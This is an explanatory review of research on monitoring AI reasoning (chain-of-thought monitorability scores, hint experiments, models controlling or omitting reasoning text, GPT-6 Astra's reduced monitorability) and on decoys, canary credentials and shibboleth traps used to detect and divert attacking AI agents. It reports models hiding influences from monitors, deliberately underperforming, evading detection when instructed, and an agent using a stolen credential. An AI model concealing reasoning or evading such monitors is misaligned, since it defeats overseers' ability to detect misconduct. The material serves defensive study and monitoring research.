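Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour from what it observes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the research paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 tests of three kinds:

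- Intervention tests change one thing in the agent's input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property tests concern something about the result that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict it from the agent's reasoning or actions.

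The score multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it:

$$\text{score} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, even if cheating is so rare that flagging nothing is nearly always right. A monitor that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.25.

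In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

Actions alone are weak evidence when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Its wrong answers look like those of a model that can't do better, so a monitor needs other evidence of intent. Highly destructive actions are easier to catch because they are often incriminating on their own.

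One of the 2025 tests looked for reasoning about pleasing the user and gave very low scores. This fits the architectural argument, because agreeing with the user takes no long calculation, so the model need not write out any reasoning about it.

Others have since used the same tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an openly available model of similar size, on the process tasks and on one test with hard science questions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which revises many tokens at once over several passes instead of writing them one by one. The argument about layers doesn't apply to such a model in the same way, because the model could do part of a calculation while revising a draft. Its monitorability was still similar to that of the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning.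 The comparison covers only intervention and process tests, because the model never misbehaved on the one outcome-property test that was openly available.

### What a more monitorable model costs

A developer can make an agent easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. To measure this trade-off, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest using about 100 times as much computing power in the first stage of training as the smallest. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that were equally capable in mathematics, science and programming.

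OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a large one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power for each answer. A developer with that computing power could instead let the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the small one. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what the developer gives up by choosing the small model.

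This is probably because a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its work without writing it down. If so, a developer who accepts the drawbacks of a smaller model gets an agent that would also lose more performance by leaving out its reasoning. The measurements are rough, however. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend. A small model that reasons for longer may also be too slow for some uses.

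OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Monitorability rose at first and then hardly changed, but OpenAI warned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

### Four levels of necessity

A model that needs its written reasoning to reach an answer may not need it for what the monitor is meant to detect. Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels. The table applies these levels to their example of an agent that may cheat on a programming task.

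| Level | What the agent needs its written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | Both the task and the cheat are simple |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The task takes long reasoning, but the agent can add an obvious cheat without planning it |
| 2 | Processing the monitored property | The possibility of cheating affects the reasoning at various points, but the agent never works on it specifically |
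| 3 | Several forward passes in a row that deal mainly with the property | The cheat is so complicated that the agent has to plan it step by step |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels before it. Bürger and colleagues write the last level as 3.m, where m is the number of consecutive passes the property requires.

Rationalization can explain a monitoring failure only at level 0, because from level 1 upward the model could not have had the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

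### A score for influences that go unmentioned

To test the lower levels, Bürger and colleagues ask a model the same question many times, with and without one piece of information (the attribute), and compare how often a particular answer (the target answer) appears. They use many runs because the model samples its words at random, so a different answer in a single pair of runs could be due to chance.

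Suppose it appears in 50% of runs with the attribute and 30% without it. Out of 100 runs with the attribute, 50 then give the target answer, and at most 30 of these could have come about without its influence. The attribute therefore influenced at least 20 of the 50, or 40%. In general, this minimum share is

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the rate of target answers with the attribute and $p_0$ is the rate without it. If $\pi$ is the share of target answers whose reasoning presents the attribute as an influence, the score is

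$$M = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

If 5% of the target answers in the example mention the influence, the score is $0.05/0.4 = 0.125$, which means the text mentions the influence at most one eighth as often as it occurs.

The score is lenient because $R$ can be much lower than the real share of influenced answers. Suppose a model always gives the right diagnosis when it sees a certain laboratory value, and always relies on it. Without that value, it still gets half the diagnoses right from other evidence. $R$ is then 50%, although the true share is 100%.

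Interpreting a low score also assumes that the attribute was important enough to mention. An attribute might tip only a few close decisions, so Bürger and colleagues score only cases where it raises the target rate by more than eight percentage points. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one because the formula doesn't penalize false mentions, so a model that listed every attribute as an influence would score 1. OpenAI's score does penalize them, but Bürger and colleagues argue that such experiments can rarely establish that an attribute had no influence on an answer.

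### Influences on medical diagnoses

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks where written reasoning greatly improved its accuracy. In one, it chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. In the others, it chose among 48 diseases or guessed an athlete's Olympic sport. To ensure that each case was at least at level 1, Bürger and colleagues kept only those where the model gave the target answer with a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately. For each case that passed their first screening, they drew 1,000 traces with the attribute and 1,000 without it to make the final selection, then another 1,000 of each to calculate the score.

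A language model then judged whether each trace used the attribute in its reasoning, rather than merely repeating it from the patient's file. Its judgments matched human labels in 93% to 95% of checks.

On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence, so both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also scored far below 1 on the task with 48 diseases.

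These influences might still have bypassed the written reasoning. The model could have analyzed the laboratory values in its text and considered the patient's sex only when it chose the answer. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning from runs without the attribute and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They kept the text and the model's internal state up to that point fixed, added the attribute, and had the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, which puts these failures at level 2 or above.

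The model may have used the information without naming it. For example, normal laboratory values may differ between men and women, and a model can apply the right range without writing why it chose it. A careful monitor with access to the patient's file might notice this, even though the judge would not count it as a mention. The attribute could also bias many small steps, or the model could reason about it internally and leave it out of the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

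These tests show that a model can lose much of its accuracy without written reasoning and still lose nothing by leaving one influence unmentioned. But all the influences tested were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the results do not show how often a leading model would leave out a dangerous motive.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes monitorable at level 3 if the monitored property itself requires enough consecutive steps. A model that has to plan a complicated cheat would then have to write down at least part of the plan. They did not test this. They also exclude models trained directly on their reasoning text, models with strong control over that text, and models whose reasoning is illegible.

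### Hints that take work to use

The best evidence for this hypothesis comes from experiments with hints. Dhoot repeated one of the 2025 experiments on 11 models from six families, using multiple-choice science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Some questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint stated the wrong letter. A complex hint gave a rule for calculating it, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after division by 4. Here X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

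A model can follow the simple hint without any reasoning. The rate at which models chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint was above chance for every model. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, which take several steps to use, the largest excess was 5 points.

This supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than it appears to from the numbers, because the models rarely followed complex hints and so had few chances to hide one. Nearly every model could decode nearly every type of hint when it was allowed to reason in writing, so the models probably didn't ignore the hints because they couldn't decode them. Perhaps they preferred to answer questions they already knew. When they did follow a complex hint, they generally wrote out the calculation.

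However, simple hints do not always produce rationalizations. Bürger and colleagues found that two small models sometimes followed a hint only after writing out reasoning, and did not mention the hint.

Dhoot also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode a hint, by subtracting its accuracy without written reasoning from its accuracy with it. This need depended on the model as much as on the task. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Nearly all could solve short logic puzzles without it, but two open models had to write out the steps. A developer who relies on a model needing written reasoning therefore has to measure that need again for each new model.

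Models usually wrote the calculation down even when they could decode the hint silently. For every combination of model and task, at most 30% of the answers that followed a hint concealed it. Dhoot suspects that this openness comes from training and could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. Monitors benefit from it for now, but a model could leave out the calculation in these cases without losing accuracy.

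### How well models control their reasoning text

A model that needs written reasoning to solve a task might still be able to change how that reasoning is worded. Researchers test this by checking whether the model follows harmless instructions about the text, such as writing only in lowercase letters, because they can't easily measure it by waiting for a model to deceive them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, reports results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the instructions, and often kept breaking an instruction after writing that they were failing to follow it.

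Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell with further training, and in one small model it dropped more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. These declines were encouraging because developers were making models more capable partly through longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised control only slightly.

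The results matter less for monitoring if following such instructions has little to do with hiding misconduct. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) compared how well twelve models could control their reasoning with how easy the models were to monitor. Models that were good at leaving things out of their reasoning were often harder to monitor, though this varied from test to test, whereas those good at adding something or changing the style tended to be easier to monitor. The two abilities also seem to be separate, since models that were good at one were mostly worse at the other. These correlations are rough because they come from only twelve models, but they are a reason to report the ability to leave things out separately.

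Control also differs greatly between newer models. GLM-5.2 had an average compliance score of 50% on the eight instructions that Van Deventer and colleagues used, compared with about 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for a version of OLMo.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has much more control over its reasoning than the company's earlier models. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and Astra reached 60.9%. The increase appeared for all eight types of instruction in the suite, so it is not limited to changes of style. Astra's control also grew during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the trend in March. OpenAI does not know the cause, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct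 pressure on the reasoning text during training.

In one example, OpenAI gave Astra an official's nickname and asked who the official was, but told it to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, because the question required only recall and Astra didn't need written reasoning.

Astra is also harder to monitor when nobody asks it to hide anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the release. Most of the decline comes from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. When the researchers compared longer traces of equal length, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed on several tests.

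The gap did not close on a test where a patient's opinion influenced the model's answer to a health question. Astra's reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for the answer, much like the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied, but its final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Averaged over all the tests, Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, but generally harder when the monitor also saw its reasoning.

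OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it misbehaves less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. This comparison would be stronger if both models were equally easy to monitor.

The range of tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning has also grown. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model could solve, without writing anything down, mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour. That is about ten times as long as for the problems Sol could solve this way. OpenAI saw the same improvement on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, where the model could not reason elsewhere, such as in a tool.

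This does not contradict Korbak and colleagues' argument, which concerns a limit on the number of consecutive steps in one forward pass, not the time a person would need. A model may find a shorter route or do many parts of a problem in parallel. Changes in architecture could also raise the limit. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that passes information through the same layers more than once. If so, Astra could take more steps between tokens than a model with the same number of layers but no recurrence. However, OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its text.

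Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but the researchers found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. They think the risk may therefore be largely limited to misconduct that the model can carry out without written reasoning. In those cases, the model can leave out the text without losing performance, and the half-hour problems suggest that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than Sol can.

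## Decoys on and off an attacking agent's path

A website operator controls what an attacking AI agent finds, but can't read the agent's reasoning or place a keyed mark in its actions as the agent's owner could. The operator can plant decoys, which are fake assets whose use reveals an intruder. A decoy can be an entire fake server, called a honeypot, or a single fake password or key, called a canary credential.

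Decoys work as markers because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. An employee who has their own password doesn't need a decoy password left in an old backup file, so a login with the decoy almost certainly comes from someone who has been searching the system. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) states the strongest form of this premise, calling any interaction with a decoy an unambiguous policy violation. If so, the false-positive rate is close to zero and a single event is enough to raise the alarm, whereas a green-list detector needs a fairly long text.

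A low false-positive rate doesn't make a decoy hard to avoid. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, consider a thief who finds $m$ real credentials and $k$ canaries, cannot tell them apart and takes one at random. If the detector misses a stolen canary with probability $\beta$, the chance of catching the thief is

$$\frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta)$$

If there are two real credentials and six canaries, and every use of a canary is detected, a thief who picks one credential at random has a 75% chance of being caught. But if the thief can tell which credential works, that chance can fall to zero, however many canaries there are.

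### An agent that never looked at the decoys

An intruder with a working credential may not look at any other credentials. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small web service that let anyone with a valid key export its invented records. A debugging page leaked such a key. The site also contained a backup file with a canary key and an outdated internal interface with nothing real behind it. In a second version, the interface kept linking to new pages.

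The attacker, a model with 9.7 billion parameters, read the leaked key in both versions, exported the records within six requests and never opened a decoy. Ghifiardi ran only one session of each version, so the results don't show how often this happens. In a third session, without decoys, the agent found the key but ran out of time trying wrong addresses, a failure unrelated to the defence. Still, the two successful sessions show that an agent can finish its task before a decoy beside its route has any effect.

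### A canary in place of the leak

Ghifiardi then put the canary where the leaked key had been. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model attacked three versions of the service in 20 sessions each. Any client that used the canary was blocked for 15 minutes.

| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
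| Offers a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session where the attacker was not blocked, it read the canary but sent a different, invalid credential and then used up its turns.

The sessions came in matched sets, so each attack on the leaking version has a counterpart on the version with the canary. If the defence made no difference, the chance that all 20 pairs would differ in the same direction is $2/2^{20}$, about 2 in a million. But removing the page, an ordinary repair known as hardening, alone stopped all 20 thefts, so the canary added detection but no measured prevention.

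The experiment could hardly have shown that the canary prevented additional thefts, because the repair had already stopped them all. A canary might still prevent a theft on a system with a second weakness, if the defender blocks the intruder before they find that weakness. In a scripted test on Google's cloud service, Ghifiardi gave an attacking client a key and had it log in to a decoy server. Within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, the service refused the client's next export, even though the key was valid. Another client completed all 100 of its requests.

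The high rate of canary use also depends on the instructions. Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to examine and where to export the records, so the experiment measures what an agent does with bait on a route it already knows, not whether it would find the bait. All the results come from one invented service and two small models, and every test except the 20-session comparison was a single run. Even in that comparison, the 95% confidence interval for an observed theft rate of zero extends to 16.1%.

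### The legitimate agent that took the bait

Ghifiardi also let several attacking agents and one legitimate agent use the service at the same time. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the canary it found there instead, and was blocked.

This contradicts the premise that only intruders touch decoys. An employee would probably ignore a stray key, but an agent may try anything that looks useful for its task. One case is not enough to estimate a false-positive rate. In a later test with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the canary and did not use it. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a canary as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with a reversible measure, such as temporarily blocking that one client.

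In the later test, the service blocked three of the five attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after offering them the canary. None of the five stole any records, but all 90 export attempts went to an address that did not exist, so the attackers would have failed even without the defence.

### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

Larger models may also fall for traps readily. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models short pieces of technical information, such as lists of files, and asked which lines the models would attack. The models chose a trap 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. When a model wrote in its reasoning that a line was a trap, it still chose to attack that line 73% of the time.

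The agent in Ghifiardi's first test behaved very differently, probably because it had a task to finish and a working key. Marking one more line in a questionnaire takes no time and carries no risk of being blocked. The answers therefore show that a model that recognises a trap doesn't reliably avoid it, but they don't show how often a live attacker would take extra steps to touch one.

The questionnaire also suggests that decoys don't distract models from real weaknesses. Decoys made the human testers choose real weaknesses 22% less often but had no statistically significant effect on the models. Prinos and colleagues therefore recommend decoys for detecting AI attackers rather than for diverting them.

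### Traps beside a real weakness

Two live experiments tested diversion directly by leaving a real weakness open beside the trap. The first, *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), placed a decoy page next to a vulnerable one. The decoy adapts its replies to the agent's actions and, once the agent seems committed, requests an API key, the credential that gives the agent's software access to its language model.

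The researchers ran each of eight attack agents with two models, three times per model. The agents broke into the real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with the trap. Two agents accounted for six of the eight fewer break-ins, and only these two gave away their API keys, in nine runs.

Three other agents used Claude models, which recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused it. They broke into the real target in 17 of 18 runs without a defence and in 16 of 18 with the trap. Refusing this trap therefore barely reduced their success, as expected when the real weakness is still open.

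In the second experiment, an optional decoy worked much better. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a fake computer that grows as the agent explores it. The website advertises a maintenance login that leads to this computer. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one, and another program records what the agent has seen so that later replies stay consistent. The real website still works as before and keeps its weakness.

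Four models each attacked 15 web applications, with three attempts at each. Without a defence, they succeeded in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs. That number stayed at 29 with 13 fixed decoys and fell to zero with the growing decoy. The agents made about half of their tool calls inside the growing decoy, and 89.5% of their claims to have completed the task relied on evidence from it.

The fixed decoys used tactics from earlier work such as Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky's *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which proposed fake credentials and endless loops for AI attackers. The agents ignored six of the 13 decoys because these had nothing to do with what the agents were trying at the time. They gave up on five more after one or two checks, and passed over the last two because the agents already had a verified route to the real target. The growing decoy avoids these problems by offering something that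 fits the agent's current plan and stands up to checking.

This is the best evidence that an optional trap can prevent attacks as well as detect them. However, the agents failed because they believed the decoy. The task did not require them to enter it, so an agent that recognised it could leave without losing anything.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker that actively looks for signs of deception. It broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence and none when they had the growing decoy. It spent 39.6% of its tool calls in the decoy, about the same as an unwarned agent using the same model. It was more careful about what it reported, as 77.6% of its claims relied on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for the unwarned agent. Wariness did not help this attacker break in, but there were only three successes to prevent. If the defence had no effect, a three-to-zero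 split in either direction would occur a quarter of the time.

### Moving the intruder to a copy

A defender can also make the real target unreachable once an intruder has revealed itself. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) describes a design in which a language model reads an application's source code before deployment, predicts up to ten places an intruder might attack, and plans decoys. During an attack, a fixed program monitors each client. If the client uses a fake credential, opens a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places, the program redirects that request and all the client's later ones to an isolated copy of the application.

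The table compares the designs, but the success rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and attackers differ. ARTEX is an attack framework that intruders have used in real break-ins.

| Defence | Attacker | Real target breached, no defence | Real target breached, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary in place of the leak (Ghifiardi) | One small model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20, as with hardening alone |
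| Adaptive decoy page (Wang, Yu and Sun) | Eight agents | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Fixed decoys (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | Four models | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Growing decoy (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | Four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
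| Isolated copy, new tasks (Roh and colleagues) | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The isolated copy did not make ARTEX much worse at attacking. ARTEX's exploits still worked on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, but only against the copy. Once the program has moved a client to the copy, the client can no longer reach the real application by recognising the decoys.

An attack on one of the predicted places exposed the attacker in 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, and a decoy exposed it in the other 23. An agent can leave decoys alone, but it can't exploit a weakness without sending something to it, so the attack itself is an inherent trace. Of the signals these defences use, this is the closest to one the intruder can't do without, but the program still has to recognise the attack. The predictions included the actual weakness in only 22 of 39 plans for the original tasks. When they missed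 it, ARTEX revealed itself by probing elsewhere first, which a more direct attacker might not do.

Roh and colleagues did not compare their design with blocking the same clients. In a typical run, the program identified ARTEX after five or six requests, so blocking might have protected the application just as well. They also ran each task only once per configuration and did not test attackers who change their network identity to look like new clients. A simple program that followed the site's links never triggered the switch to the copy, but real users do much more than follow links.

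### Gates an intruder has to pass

A decoy can also require an intruder to do something revealing before getting what it wants. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) use such decoys in *Say Shibboleth* to identify the model behind an attack and its harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. They call these decoys shibboleth traps, after a biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word showed where a speaker came from.

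One trap is a fake server that offers the keys for installing software at an electricity substation. To get them, the agent has to complete several steps:

1. It states which model it uses. The server refuses placeholders and the names of retired models.
2. It requests the keys for a particular site.
3. It writes an entry for the operator's log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
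4. The server releases the keys after accepting the last text.

Companies often require such records before a change, so the request does not look strange.

Each point where the agent has to supply something is a gate. How much a gate reveals depends on how differently two attackers would respond to it. Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminative power of a gate $g$ as

$$\delta(g)=\mathbb{E}_{c\neq c'}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\,g(A_{c'})\big)\Big]$$

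Here $c$ and $c'$ are two different combinations of model and harness, and $g(A_c)$ is the distribution of inputs from an attacker using combination $c$. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two attackers' probabilities. The formula averages this distance over all pairs of combinations.

Suppose a gate asks for a username. One model enters "admin" 90% of the time and "root" 10%, while another enters them 60% and 40% of the time. The distance between the models is $(0.3+0.3)/2 = 0.3$. Someone guessing from one login which model made it would be right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% without the login. At a distance of 1, the two models never enter the same username, so one login is enough to identify the model.

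### Declared names and writing habits

If a gate requires an agent to name its model, the distance between two attackers with different models is 1 when both answer truthfully and 0 when both give the same false name. Required free text is harder to falsify because the agent makes many choices of wording, order and detail, and each adds a little evidence about which model wrote it. Pasquini and colleagues identify a model by counting short sequences of letters in its text and comparing the counts with those for known models.

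When agents weren't trying to hide, the name they declared identified the right one of 15 models in 88% to 90% of runs on the two traps that collect both names and text. The text alone did so in 36% to 54%. Many agents gave false names, usually those of older models, but they often gave the true one as well. Using the name where there was a valid one and the text otherwise identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

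When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, accuracy at identifying the models by name fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy from text fell only from 81% to 77%, so text became more accurate than names. Apart from the name field, the instruction hardly changed how the models wrote. This test used one trap and one task, and the researchers had examples of all six models' writing.

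A stricter rule ignored any name for which the defender had no writing sample, and this raised the combined accuracy under concealment from 8% to 79%. All the false names belonged to models outside the set of 15, and the rule would not have rejected a false name from inside it.

The agents also had no instructions to disguise their style. The gate requires a change record, but any competent writer could supply one without the identifying habits, like the word "quietly" in AI-written prose. Rewording might hide these habits, but Pasquini and colleagues did not test this.

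Harnesses leave a different kind of evidence. Some hide part of certain passwords or keys before the model sees them, and each has its own rules for which to hide and how. If a trap displays a key and the agent sends back a shortened version, the way it was shortened can identify the harness. Another trap delays its reply for 150 seconds and records when the agent's software stops waiting. Using rules written before the test, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. The model can sometimes obscure this evidence, for example by setting its own time limit.

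### Asking and requiring

A separate experiment shows how much it matters that the agent must report its model to get the keys. Pasquini and colleagues removed the required field from the substation trap and instead planted a message telling the agent to report its model to another address. The agent could ignore this message and still get the keys. None of the 30 runs with the message revealed the true model, compared with 14 of 15 runs with the required field.

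The two versions also differ in how suspicious they look. The planted message was a well-known form of attack on language models, and every agent recognised it as one, but no agent treated the required field as hostile during its attack. The difference between 0 of 30 and 14 of 15 is therefore due partly to the requirement and partly to the disguise, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

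### What an intruder forgoes by refusing

The keys behind a shibboleth trap are fake, so an agent loses something by refusing the gate only if it can't tell the trap from a genuine service that makes the same demand, and therefore refuses both. Suppose an agent finds ten servers that require a change record, four with real keys and six with fake ones. If it passes every gate, it gets four sets of real keys and leaves evidence on six traps. If it refuses every gate, it leaves no such evidence but loses the four sets of real keys. If it can recognise the six traps, it can refuse only those and lose nothing.

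A defender could instead put the real keys behind the gate. Every intruder who wants them would then have to pass through it, but every legitimate user would too, so passing through would no longer be evidence of an intrusion. The defender would have to look for evidence in the content, as with written reasoning that a task requires.

None of these studies measured what an agent loses by refusing a required gate. Pasquini and colleagues measured compliance, and found that 87% to 99% of agents declared some name, depending on the trap. The Claude-based agents that refused to give up their API keys lost almost nothing, but that trap was optional. A direct test would mix genuine services with traps that make the same demand, and compare agents that pass every gate with agents that refuse. Ghifiardi's unprotected service suggests that the loss could be total. All 20 sessions succeeded, but the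 leaked key was the only known way to the records, so an agent that refused to use any key it found would have exported nothing.

The loss shrinks as agents get better at recognising decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified common honeypots with publicly available designs 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time when they did not. *Honeyval* tested honeypots imitating 16 applications and found that attacking agents detected honeypots run by language models far less often than honeypots that follow fixed rules, even when the attackers were leading models.
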